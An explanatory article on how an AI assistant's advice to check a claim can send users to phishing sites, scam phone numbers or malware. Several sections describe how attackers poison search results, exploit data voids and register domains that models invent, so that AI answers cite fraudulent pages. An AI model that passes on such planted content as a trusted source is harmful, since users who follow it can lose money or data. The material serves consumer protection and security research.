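# When an AI assistant's advice to verify a claim exposes the user to harm

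## What it means to tell a user to check

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude answer questions using a language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Their answers contain mistakes, and the companies that make them ask people to check anything important. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users on its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* to check sources "by visiting links directly" when accuracy matters. The assistants give similar advice in their answers, such as opening a page, running a search or calling a number.

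A user who follows advice to check a claim can catch a mistake. The same advice can also lead them to a deliberately misleading page, to *phishing* (imitating a trusted party to obtain passwords, payments or access), or to *malware* (software that harms or spies on the person who installs it).

A large part of the public now gets answers this way. In September 2025 Yonder surveyed 4,189 UK adults for the consumer organisation Which?. *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, the Which? report on the survey, found that 51% search the internet with AI tools in their personal lives, which Which? equates to more than 25 million people. It found that 24% do so at least a few times a week, while 82% use ordinary search engines that often. Of the AI users, 47% trust the results to a reasonable or great extent, and 23% often or always compare one AI tool's results with another's. Use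 has probably grown since. In November 2026 Abu-Fadel (2026) reported, in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, that 38% of respondents in nine countries had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025, citing the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026).

### Five forms of invitation

An *invitation to verify* is anything in an assistant's answer that sends the user to check a claim. The *route* is how the user checks it, for example by searching the web or calling the phone number printed on a bank card. Invitations come in five forms.

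| Form | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Link | "You can confirm this on the bank's security page", with a web address behind the words |
| Suggested search | "Search for the bank's fraud number" |
| Cited source | A sentence about refund rules, with a small numbered reference to the page it came from |
| Contact detail | "Ring the bank and ask", followed by a phone number |
| Test to run | "Paste this command into your computer to see whether it has the fault" |

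A citation counts as telling the user to check even when the answer doesn't mention checking, because a reader who doubts the sentence will click on the reference. Some suggested searches come from the software around the model. For example, when Gemini searches the web for an answer, Google also returns search suggestions that an app can display.

These forms can be combined, and an invitation to check can be vaguer than any of them. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), a study of AI tools against messaging scams, reproduces an answer in which a model judges that a recruiter's approach is not a scam, then adds "Still verify before you proceed". The answer suggests asking for the company's name and checking that the company exists. But the first step relies on the recruiter, and a scammer could pass the second by giving the name of a real company. The user needs an *independent route*,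 one that the person behind the original falsehood is unlikely to control.

### Where an address comes from

Some assistants answer from their training alone. When a user asks for a web address, such an assistant doesn't look it up but predicts it, as it does all its text. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why this works for some things and fails for others. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but arbitrary facts that rarely appear in the training text follow no pattern that a model could learn. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of one of them, Adam Kalai, it gave three different wrong dates.

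OpenAI's argument can be extended to web addresses and phone numbers, which it does not cover. The home page of a large bank appears in so much text that a model will probably reproduce it correctly. The fraud line of a small building society is more like Kalai's birthday, a string of digits that appears in few places and can't be worked out from other digits. Web addresses also follow enough of a pattern that a wrong guess can look right. For example, a bank's name followed by "/security/report-fraud" is plausible whether or not the page exists. A *hallucinated address* is a web address that a model makes up because it looks plausible. If its domain name (the part that someone has to register and pay for) is still free, an attacker can register it and wait for visitors. A *phantom domain* is a hallucinated domain name that an attacker could register or already has.

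A *search-connected assistant* retrieves web pages before it answers. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for developers who build on Claude, describes the process. The model decides from the user's request whether to search. If it does, Anthropic's system runs the search and returns the results to the model. This may happen several times before the model writes its answer and cites sources. Developers can restrict the search to a list of approved domains; otherwise, the model works with whatever the search returns.

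An assistant with a search tool may still write out a phone number from memory. Claude, for example, searches when a request depends on current or changing information, which includes details about specific organisations, but answers directly when it treats the matter as stable knowledge. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to look for cited web sources in the response as a sign that a search took place. A citation identifies the page the model drew on, but doesn't show whether that page is trustworthy. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) also found made-up web addresses among the citations of search-connected models.

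### The steps of a check

In an invented case, a user shows an assistant a text message that appears to come from their bank and asks whether it is real. The assistant replies, "Search for the bank's fraud number and call it."

People bring such messages to assistants. In *Scam operations* (2025), OpenAI says one of its investigators pasted a screenshot of a fraudulent text message, supposedly from TikTok recruiters, into ChatGPT, which identified it as a scam. The company's newsletter *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* puts "scam checks" at around 15 million messages a month worldwide.

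Every check of this kind follows the same steps: the assistant is unsure of a claim and suggests a way to check it, then the user follows the suggestion, judges what they find, and acts. Harm can arise at any step.

**The assistant is unsure.** Sometimes an assistant should be unsure but isn't. If it wrongly calls the bank's message genuine, the user doesn't check and may fall into *overreliance*, accepting an assistant's answer when it is wrong. Models vary widely in how often they decline to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its 2025 model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. A later model from the same year, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The two gave nearly the same share of right answers (24% and 22%), so almost all of the difference came from how often they guessed.

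A *calibrated hedge* is a statement of doubt whose strength matches how often the assistant is wrong on such claims. A *blanket disclaimer* is the same warning attached to every answer, however reliable, so it doesn't help the user decide which ones to check.

**The advice names a way to check.** In the bank case, the assistant gives no number, only a search to run. If it had given a number, the model might have made it up or copied it from a page where a fraudster had put it. The latter can happen through *search poisoning*, which means planting or promoting pages so that search engines and assistants pick them up. A model is unlikely to recognise a bad web address from the address alone. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) says that language models "lack built-in URL intelligence", so the experimenters gave the models trust scores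 from an outside rating service.

Our user follows the advice and types the bank's name and "fraud number" into a search engine. The assistant has never seen the results, which may include a fraudster's page. The top result may also be another AI answer. Ofcom's *From apps to AI search* (December 2025) put the share of UK searches with an AI summary at about 30%. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 60% of US adults read such summaries. A user looking for a second source may therefore get an answer from a second model that draws on the same pages as the first.

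The danger is greater in a *data void*, a search topic with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones fill the results. An obscure lender's fraud line might be a data void, as might the name of an investment scheme invented last month. A big bank's fraud line is unlikely to be one.

Following a link can itself do harm, because a web address can carry information. In *ChatGPT generated links*, OpenAI gives the harmless example of a car-search link that includes the user's city, then warns that a third party can lie to ChatGPT or give it malicious instructions. Clicking the resulting link can send out data the user would have kept private, before the user has a chance to judge the page.

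**The user judges the page.** It shows the bank's logo and a phone number. Fraudsters can copy a logo, so the user has to check the domain name or already know the number, and someone who knew the number would not have searched for it. Technical checks are of limited help. A *liveness check* tests only whether a web address leads to an existing page, so a working phishing site passes. Users can also dismiss a genuine warning because the real page looks unfamiliar.

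The user then calls the number. If it belongs to the bank, a member of staff can tell them whether the text message was real. If it belongs to a criminal, the user is arguably worse off than before they asked the assistant. They had no prior reason to trust the text message, but having made the call themselves, they believe they have reached the fraud department and expect questions about their identity and account.

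### For and against the advice

If assistants never suggested a check, they would avoid sending anyone to a bad page, but they could leave users to act on errors, as a test that Which? ran in September 2025 suggests. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes how the organisation put 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools and had its experts mark 228 answers. The best tool scored 71%. One question, about how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, contained a deliberate error, because the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on the full sum, which could have put a saver in breach of the tax rules. Checking the official limit would have exposed it. The reviewers were also surprised at how seldom the tools told people with legal and financial questions to consult a registered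 professional.

The tools have changed since that test, but their makers still ask users to check the answers. In the Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*, Nick Turley of OpenAI said the company will advise users to double-check "until we are provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". In response to Which?, Google pointed to reminders in the Gemini app to double-check, and Microsoft pointed to the linked citations in Copilot's answers.

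Yet in the same test, when asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity presented links to paid refund companies while discussing the free tool from HMRC, the UK tax authority. Laughlin says these companies are notorious for high fees and spurious charges, and reports accounts of fraudulent claims. A user who followed the standing advice to open the links would have found both the official service and an expensive alternative, with the assistant appearing to endorse both.

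OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use* tells people to "check citations, open links, and verify details", and OpenAI's page on generated links tells them to review the website behind a link and make sure they trust it. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but together they leave the hardest part, deciding whether an unfamiliar site deserves trust, to a person who asked the assistant because they did not know the answer. The user with the suspicious text message must decide alone whether to believe it if the assistant says nothing, or rely on results that nobody has examined if it carelessly says "search for the number". Which is worse depends on how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how safe the suggested way of checking is.

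### Recommending a site and advising a check

Inviting a user to verify a claim is different from making a recommendation. If a user asks where to buy running shoes and the assistant names a shop, the shop is the answer, whereas a page the assistant names so that the user can confirm something it has just said is supposed to test the answer. Nearly all the available measurements concern recommendations or something close to them. The tax-refund links were recommendations, and *Scam2Prompt* (2025) looks for malicious addresses in program code that models write on request. Rao and colleagues come nearer to measuring invitations to verify, because a citation is one of the five forms, but they measured only whether the cited pages exist, not whether the pages were safe or what readers did with them.

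Applying such figures to advice to check is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for the model's behavior than for the user's. The same model, with the same search tool, produces the address in both cases, so if it tends to supply bad addresses when recommending, it should also do so when advising a check. How the user will behave is much less certain. Someone checking a claim may be more alert than a shopper, but could equally be less alert if they assume that a page offered as proof must be sound.

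## Web addresses the assistant makes up

Suppose the user with the suspicious text message banks with a small building society. The assistant tells them to check the message on the society's fraud page and gives them a link. If the model made up the link's domain name, the user will usually see an error message and lose a few seconds, but the link becomes dangerous once a criminal owns the domain.

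### From a guess to an attack

*Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how a criminal would exploit these made-up addresses. The criminal first asks AI models the questions that customers ask, such as where to log in or how to update a payment card, and notes every domain in the answers that nobody has registered. They then register the most promising ones, which costs little. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) found in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* that phishers favour newer domain endings such as ".top" and ".shop", which can cost as little as $1. Next the criminal puts up a copy of the company's website, which took only hours in the cases Unit 42 observed. They don't have to send emails or buy adverts to attract victims, because the assistant gives the link to anyone who asks the right question.

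The plan works only if the model keeps making up the same domain, because otherwise the criminal wouldn't know which one to buy. Unit 42 therefore ranks made-up domains by persistence (how consistently a model produces the same one, even at its most predictable setting) and by agreement (whether different models produce the same one for the same question). In *Phantom Squatting*, a CircleID commentary on Unit 42's report, the computer scientist Nabil Benamar explains that separately trained models might agree because they have learned the same naming patterns and so extend a company's name in the same way.

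People make this kind of mistake too. Bonderud's *Spooky action* describes a 2024 conference paper that used the term "phantom domains" for links to addresses nobody had ever registered. Web developers had mistyped the addresses or left them in as placeholders. A model's mistake can reach more people than a typo on one website, because the model can give the same wrong domain to thousands of users.

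### Why filters miss a new domain

Browsers use blocklists of addresses already reported or detected as dangerous to help them warn users. A domain that a criminal registered this morning isn't on any of these lists. Reputation scores don't help either, because a domain needs some history before it can get a bad score. Criminals can delay detection by showing a harmless page to automated phishing scanners and the phishing page to human visitors.

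Lim and colleagues studied 690,502 phishing domains from July 2021 to October 2024. They classed about two thirds as domains that attackers had registered for phishing, and the rest as legitimate sites that attackers had broken into. The median domain registered for phishing reached a blocklist 16.3 days after registration. That probably overstates how long users were exposed, since an attacker may leave a domain idle before using it. The delay was far shorter for some heavily imitated brands, at 1.4 days for the US Postal Service and 1.3 days for the retailer Ozon, but a small building society is unlikely to get that much attention.

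A liveness check likewise exposes a made-up domain only until someone registers it.

### Netcraft's login test

In July 2025, the security company Netcraft published an early measurement of this problem in *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*. Its researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, in plain language, where to log in to 50 brands. In one question, the user had lost a bookmark. In another, the user asked for the official website and added "I want to make sure I'm on the right site", which is close to a request for verification.

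Over several rounds, the models gave 131 hostnames (full site names, including any prefix such as "login."), which belonged to 97 domains. The brands owned 64 of the domains. Another 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and 5 belonged to unrelated businesses. So 33 of the 97 domains, or 34%, didn't belong to the brands. Netcraft's summary applies the 34% to the hostnames, but its breakdown is by domain.

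Netcraft counts each domain once, however often the models gave it, so its results don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. A model that gave a bank's real domain 99 times and a made-up one once would score 50%. The test shows that the models made up login addresses in response to ordinary questions, but not how often a user would meet one. Netcraft also says that credit unions and regional banks fared worse than global brands, as expected for rarely mentioned addresses, but it gives no figures.

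A more serious objection is that the models apparently had no live search. Netcraft doesn't mention any, and it separately discusses Perplexity, an assistant connected to search, for recommending a phishing page that really existed. Rao and colleagues found that 5.4% of the 336 addresses cited by GPT-4.1 with search had apparently never existed. The comparison is loose because GPT-4.1 was answering research questions and the count includes both missing pages on real sites and dead domains. Still, it suggests that Netcraft's 34% is a poor estimate for an assistant that looks addresses up.

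### Unit 42's larger test

Unit 42 ran a much larger test. It used a program to research the products and customer portals of 913 brands, in sectors from finance and healthcare to government and gambling, and write 685,339 prompts about them, roughly 750 per brand. The prompts exploited known weaknesses of language models, such as the tendency to accept a false premise. One prompt assumed that a postal service's online marketplace had an "administrative dashboard" and asked for it. Unit 42 gave the prompts to two small, unnamed models released in April and June 2025. It ran each prompt at three settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is.

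The answers contained about 2.1 million different addresses. Threat databases flagged 13,229 of them (0.61%) as malicious, two thirds of those for malware and 16% for phishing. These sites already existed, so the models may have learned some of the addresses from their training text instead of making them up. Another 809,455 (37%) did not resolve, meaning that the domain name system, the internet's directory of site names, did not link them to a server. Unit 42 sorts these by which part the model made up.

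| Made-up part | Share of non-resolving addresses | Who could put a page there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A page on a registered domain | 49.7% | The domain's owner |
| A subdomain (a prefix such as "admin.") of a registered domain | 39.5% | The domain's owner |
| The whole domain | 10.8% | Anyone who registers it |

A user who follows a made-up page address on their bank's real domain gets an error from the bank, which is only a nuisance. A made-up address on a free hosting service can be dangerous, because anyone can claim a page or subdomain there. The page that Perplexity recommended, an imitation of the US bank Wells Fargo, was on one such service, Google Sites.

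The April model's addresses failed to resolve more often than the June model's (44.6% against 27.5%), but 20.0% of the June model's failures were on domains it had made up entirely. Based on these percentages, the June model produced well over half of all the made-up domains. A model that makes up fewer addresses overall can therefore be more useful to a criminal.

Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's output less random, didn't solve the problem. At the highest temperature, 1.5, 43.1% of addresses failed to resolve, compared with 32.5% at 0.7 and 34.6% at 0.1, where a model nearly always picks the most likely continuation. The share of malicious addresses stayed around 0.6% throughout. A low temperature may even help an attacker, because the made-up addresses that still appear are the ones a model repeats most reliably.

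These percentages don't measure how often ordinary users receive bad links. Unit 42 designed its prompts to make models invent addresses, and discarded every answer without an address and every "I don't know". It also used small, cheap models that were about a year old when the report came out. Some of the addresses counted as made up may be real but work only inside a company's network. Palo Alto Networks also sells products that block malicious domains, so it gains if customers find the threat alarming. Unit 42 and Netcraft both asked for addresses outright, so applying their results to links that an assistant offers for checking a claim is an inference, though a reasonable one, since the model produces the address in the same way.

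### How many domains are open to attackers

Unit 42 says the 809,455 non-resolving addresses reduce to about 250,000 domains that an attacker could register. It also says that 10.8% of those addresses, about 87,630, had an unregistered root domain. As worded, these statements contradict each other. Each address has one root domain, so 87,630 addresses can yield at most 87,630 unregistered domains, and fewer if any share a root domain.

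The rest of the report suggests that the labels "page", "subdomain" and "domain" may describe only the form of the address, not whether anyone owns the domain underneath. In one of Unit 42's cases, the models produced an address that began with "admin." on a domain resembling the name of a postal service's app. In form that is a made-up subdomain, but the domain was also unregistered, and an attacker later bought it. Unit 42's sorting method also supports this reading, because it used a directory lookup, which tests the site name and ignores the page. A made-up page on a working website would pass that lookup, so the 49.7% labelled as made-up pages must have had site names that didn't resolve, and many of their domains may have been unregistered.

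If so, the figure of 250,000 could be right, and Unit 42 is wrong to describe the other 89% of addresses as being on registered domains. Alternatively, 250,000 could be the number of distinct domains behind all the non-resolving addresses, including domains that are already registered. The number attackers could register would then be below 87,630, and perhaps closer to 27,000 if about three addresses share each domain, as they do across the whole set. Unit 42 doesn't say which reading is correct. The first seems more likely, given the postal case, but the 250,000 figure shouldn't be quoted without this caveat.

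### Whether attackers follow the models

Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations. It says it predicted domains 18 to 51 days before attackers registered them. The cases it describes have lead times of 23, 35, 40, 45 and 51 days. None has a lead time of 18 days, although Unit 42 also lists a domain ending in "benefitsportal" without dates.

An attacker registered the domain for the imitation postal app on April 10, 2026, 51 days after the models produced it on February 18. On the site, the attacker copied the postal service's colours, claimed a 4.8-star rating and more than two million users, and offered a malicious Android app. Both models also made up addresses, at all three temperatures, on a domain resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace. An attacker registered that domain 23 days later, on March 31, and installed a phishing kit called Montana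 Empire, which collected card details and identity documents and let its operator relay one-time passcodes by hand.

These cases show that models and phishers arrive at the same names, but not that the phishers got the names from a model. The Montana Empire attacker used an AI coding assistant, and Unit 42 infers that the domain came from the same kind of prediction. But the logs it describes concern copying shop pages and writing code, not choosing a name. Phishers have long added words such as "login" to a brand, as Lim and colleagues note, and a model that has learned how companies name their sites will do the same. One of Unit 42's cases is a betting company's name followed by "-login".

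Two other cases are weaker still as predictions. An attacker had registered a domain imitating a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. Unit 42 presents this as evidence that models and criminals arrive at the same domains independently, which is fair, but then we can infer little from a match about where the criminal got the idea. The domain imitating a European retail bank had existed before it was re-registered, so a model could have learned it. With a watchlist as long as Unit 42's, some matches would also happen by chance, but Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the watchlisted domains anyone registered, or how many matches a simple list of brand names plus "login" or "app" would have produced.

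If the assistant supplies a domain that a phisher owns, a user who clicks the link arrives at the phisher's page, regardless of how the phisher chose the name. But Unit 42 doesn't show that any victim arrived through an assistant, so this last step of the attack is plausible but not observed.

### Invented software packages

Programmers met this problem earlier with packages, the ready-made pieces of code they install by name from public registries. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register such a name and fill the package with malware, which is called slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 coding prompts to each of five models in April 2026 and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models made up 104 names in common. A 2024 study with the same prompts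 had found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, so the best models had barely improved.

Churilov also measured how often people register invented names, which Unit 42 did not. People registered 25 of 2,282 names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some of the others may belong to researchers or defenders. Churilov's list of the 104 shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but people registered only 1 of them, compared with 24 of the 2,178 other names, or about 1% in each case. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it gives no sign that attackers rushed to register the published names. The rate for domains could well be lower because domains cost money to register and packages don't, but it could also be higher because a fake bank site may be worth more to a criminal than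 a fake package.

The study also shows that such counts can easily be too high. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth when Churilov checked packages against the live registries instead of old lists and stopped counting correct code as errors.

### Newer assistants and live search

Assistants now search more often, which should reduce the number of addresses they write from memory. The most recent evidence is *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It counted a cited link as made up if the site reported the page missing and a large web archive had no copy. By that test, about 2% of ChatGPT's links and 1% of Claude's were made up.

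About 5% of ChatGPT's cited links came from the model's memory, and 87 of those 8,930 links (1%) appeared to be made up. The rate was 2% for links taken from search results. A model can't have made up an address that a search engine gave it, so many of the links in that 2% probably led to real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them.

These figures are reassuring about made-up pages, but they are weak evidence about made-up domains. An unregistered domain has no site to return a "page not found" error. Amani and colleagues put such failures in an "unknown" category with timeouts and sites that block automated visitors, and about 10% of ChatGPT's links ended up there. Rao and colleagues tried 600 links from a similar category in a real browser and found that 89% were live or merely blocked. If the same held for ChatGPT's links, about 1% of the total would be dead, and an unknown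 share of those would be made-up domains. The links from memory were also easy to get right, because most went to well-known sites, above all Wikipedia in ChatGPT's case, rather than to the fraud pages of small lenders.

Assistants vary widely in how often they search the web. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 83%. If two people ask different assistants the same question, one may therefore get a link found by searching and the other a link the model predicted without searching.

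People do click on wrong links. *New Study*, by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, examined the addresses that visitors reached from AI assistants. About 1% of the addresses reached from ChatGPT led to a page with "404" or "not found" in its title, compared with 0.58% for Claude and 0.21% for Gemini. Ahrefs used visitor statistics from working websites, so its data would not include clicks on unregistered domains.

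A direct test would be to ask today's assistants, with search turned on, for the login and fraud pages of small banks and other little-known institutions, then check who owns each domain in the answers. Nobody appears to have published such a test of the models released in late 2026.

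## Fraudulent sites and phone numbers in cited sources and search results

An assistant that searches the web has less need to make up an address, but the pages it finds may belong to criminals. A fraudster can publish a page that the assistant then finds and shows to the user as a source, without having to guess which domain a model will invent.

### How a planted page becomes a source

A fraudster who wants calls from customers of the small building society in the earlier example can begin by publishing the society's name next to their own phone number in as many places as possible. Morris, in *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers*, cites a Wired report that scammers do this on the web pages that feed AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries at the top of search results. This needn't cost much money. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging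 AI-Powered Search Engines*, assume an attacker whose only means are buying domains, building websites, posting on public platforms and using the usual tricks for ranking high in search results.

A customer then asks the assistant for the society's fraud line. The search system returns the pages that best match the question, including those the fraudster wrote to match such questions. The model receives the question together with the text of those pages and uses both to write its answer. Luo and colleagues write this as M(Q ‖ S(Q)) = R, where Q is the question, S(Q) is what the search returns, M is the model and R is the answer. The attacker changes only S(Q), leaving the model and the customer's ordinary question untouched.

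The summary also leaves out much of what might have put the customer on guard, such as an odd domain name or a badly made page. The customer sees the society's name, a phone number and a small citation in the same confident prose as the rest of the answer, so it looks as though someone has vetted them. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl in which AI models recommended a nonexistent company in up to 100% of test runs.

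One web page can be enough to manipulate an AI search tool's answer if there is little else on the subject. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) recounts how a technology journalist used a single page on his own website to get several major search tools to name him the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study that found that AI search tools filter out 99.78% of traditional search-spam attacks, but that text written for AI retrieval doubles the rate at which manipulated content reaches the answers.

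Luo and colleagues tested something closer to phishing. They built an "official" website about an invented subject and, about three weeks later, an imitation with the same name but a different domain ending. They added "(Official Website)" to the imitation's title, along with a notice that the first site was untrustworthy. They then asked Perplexity about the subject, using eight underlying models. With all eight, Perplexity treated the imitation as authentic and warned users about the real site, and with six it drew on the imitation alone. This was an extreme data void because nobody else had written about the subject, so the result doesn't show that a fraudster could displace a large bank's website in the same way.

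### Searches built from malicious sites

Luo and colleagues also made an early measurement of how often AI search products pass on malicious pages that already exist. Around the end of 2024, they collected about 24,000 addresses from three threat databases, kept those that led to working sites with valid security certificates, checked these by hand and drew 100 at random. All 100 would therefore have passed a liveness check. A model produced five keywords for each site from the page's title and headings, such as "MetaMask, crypto wallet, blockchain apps, gateway, recovery mode". The researchers then entered the keywords into seven AI search products.

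They report that 47% of the responses were risky, meaning that a malicious site appeared somewhere in them. (Their own counts, 337 of 700, give 48%.) In 34% of responses, the answer itself cited a malicious site. That figure falls to 24% if answers that also warned the user or pointed out the genuine site are excluded.

The researchers then used a model to turn each set of keywords into a question a person might type. The table shows how many answers out of 100 cited a malicious site with no warning.

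| Product | Keywords | Natural-language question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 5 |
| Copilot | 14 | 11 |
| Doubao | 10 | 18 |
| Grok | 41 | 44 |
| Kimi | 32 | 40 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 18 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 29 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that natural-language questions are generally safer, but this depended on the product. With such questions, the share of risky responses fell from 48% to 44%. The number of responses that cited a malicious site without a warning barely changed, from 169 to 165 out of 700, because four products improved and the other three got worse by almost as much.

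ChatGPT's searches returned about three malicious addresses per keyword query, more than most of the other products, but its answers cited only 13% of them. The rest stayed in the longer list of pages consulted, which a user normally has to click to open. In 40 of the 100 keyword queries, malicious sites appeared only in that list. In those cases, a user who checked the whole list could have landed on a harmful page that they would have avoided by reading only the answer.

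The third kind of query most resembles a check. Luo and colleagues took malicious addresses that a product had returned earlier and entered each one on its own, as a user might do to find out more about a link. They found that this tended to raise the risk. Their counts add up to 70 addresses that a product had first presented with a warning or alongside the genuine site. When the researchers entered the bare address, the product cited 55 of these without a warning. Some increase in citations is automatic, since an answer about an address will naturally cite it, but that doesn't explain why the warnings disappeared. The researchers didn't ask whether the sites were safe, and a direct question might have produced better answers. Still, a user who pastes a link back into an assistant shouldn't treat a description without a warning as evidence that the site is safe.

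None of these percentages measures how often people encounter harmful content in everyday use. Luo and colleagues started from malicious pages and searched with words taken from them, which made the products more likely to find those pages. Their definition of harmful content also covers piracy, gambling and adult sites, which are a different problem from fake bank sites. The products have also changed a great deal in two years (ChatGPT Search then ran on GPT-4o).

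### Ordinary questions about banks and shops

Questions that people actually ask give a better estimate of how often malicious links appear in everyday use. In its June 2026 research, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers, with questions such as "How do I access my {brand} account online?" It found malicious links in about 50 of 2,905 responses (1.7%). Those links made up 0.28% of the 20,706 links in all the responses.

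The 2026 result can't be compared with the 34% from Netcraft's 2025 test, which counted domains that were mostly unregistered or inactive, because the links in the 2026 test led to sites that attackers already controlled. Copilot's first link in one answer went to an imitation of the Wells Fargo login page. When asked "What is the official Kohl's website?", an AI search tool recommended a fake shop. A person who asks that question may well be trying to check a link they already have, so among these measurements, the Kohl's case is about the closest to someone acting on an invitation to verify. Netcraft sells protection against such sites, and its test covered only large brands, which have many genuine pages.

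Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, found higher rates for shopping. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, from Lululemon and Birkenstock to much smaller names. The questions included where to buy the brand and what its regional websites were. According to Antipov's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026), Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall.

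Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% told the user to avoid it. So about 5% of all answers recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned users in 24% of its answers that contained one, a figure Landymore (2026) also notes in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*. If Podqi collected equal numbers of answers from each assistant, which would fit the overall 9%, then Perplexity and Gemini together would have warned users in only about 3% of theirs.

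Podqi used "risky" broadly, to cover shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned domains. Someone who orders from a counterfeit seller may still receive a product, and an abandoned domain harms nobody until a fraudster takes it over. Podqi also sells a remedy for the problem it measured. It wrote the questions itself, so the results don't show how many shoppers clicked on a risky link or lost money.

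The differences between questions are probably more useful than the overall rate. Answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery included risky sites 16% of the time, and assistants sometimes named a regional shop for a brand that had none. In one answer, Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official Stüssy shop and its goods as authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. These results fit the idea of a data void, since anyone can set up a site that appears in searches for "brand name Germany" when a small brand has no German website.

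Between the two rounds in September, the share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7%. Antipov gives no reason for the fall. The assistants' makers may have fixed something, but answers also vary a lot from one run to the next. In Fractl's experiment, roughly half of the suggested brands changed when the researchers asked the same question twice. A fall that large across thousands of answers is unlikely to be pure chance, but two rounds in one month are too few to show a trend.

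Podqi's rates are for shoppers looking for somewhere to buy, and Netcraft's are for users trying to log in, so applying them to users who are verifying a claim is again an inference. The rate could be lower for a user checking a bank's fraud page than for one looking for a cheap handbag, and higher for a user checking something obscure.

### Cloned shops with no original

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results included clones of online shops, such as the shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley and the furnishings retailer Dunelm. According to TechSpot, a shopper would see a neat list of bags with prices and links, some of which led to convincing copies. The fraudsters took orders, delivered nothing and stole the buyers' payment details.

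Russell & Bromley had recently disappeared as an independent retailer, and Android Authority reports that the scammers exploited this. Once a company closes its website, copies no longer have to compete with it in search results and may become the best match for the company's name. Landymore's *ChatGPT Caught Recommending "Products" That Are Just Scams* describes the sites as clones of defunct originals. Ask Silver's researchers suspect "AI poisoning", the deliberate planting of content aimed at AI models, but they haven't established it. The absence of the original site may be enough to explain the Russell & Bromley case, but it can't explain the copy of Dunelm's site.

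The closure also undermines the standard advice. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* relays a recommendation from Report Fraud, the UK's fraud reporting service, that shoppers unsure about a link should go to the retailer's website separately. This works well for Dunelm. But a shopper who tries it with Russell & Bromley is looking for an official shop that no longer exists, and the search may lead them back to the clones. They need to know that the shop has closed, which they're unlikely to learn by searching for its handbags.

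### Planted support numbers

Phone numbers are harder to judge than web addresses. A careful reader may spot a wrong domain name, but a fraudster's phone number looks just like a company's.

*Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (Android Authority, August 2025) describes several cases. Alex Rivlin, a business owner, searched Google for Royal Caribbean's customer service number to book a cruise shuttle. He called the number in the AI Overview and gave his card details to the person who answered, who made unauthorised charges. Another user searched for how to fix a misspelled name on a Southwest Airlines ticket, and the overview included a scam number although the user hadn't asked for one. A third reported a false British Airways number, which no longer appeared in the results three months later. Google told the Washington Post that it was aware of the problem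 and had acted against certain numbers.

These are individual accounts, mostly from social media, so they can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that it lasted. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026), citing Wired, was still describing the same pattern in March 2026. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025), says that scammers also exploited OpenAI's systems in the same way.

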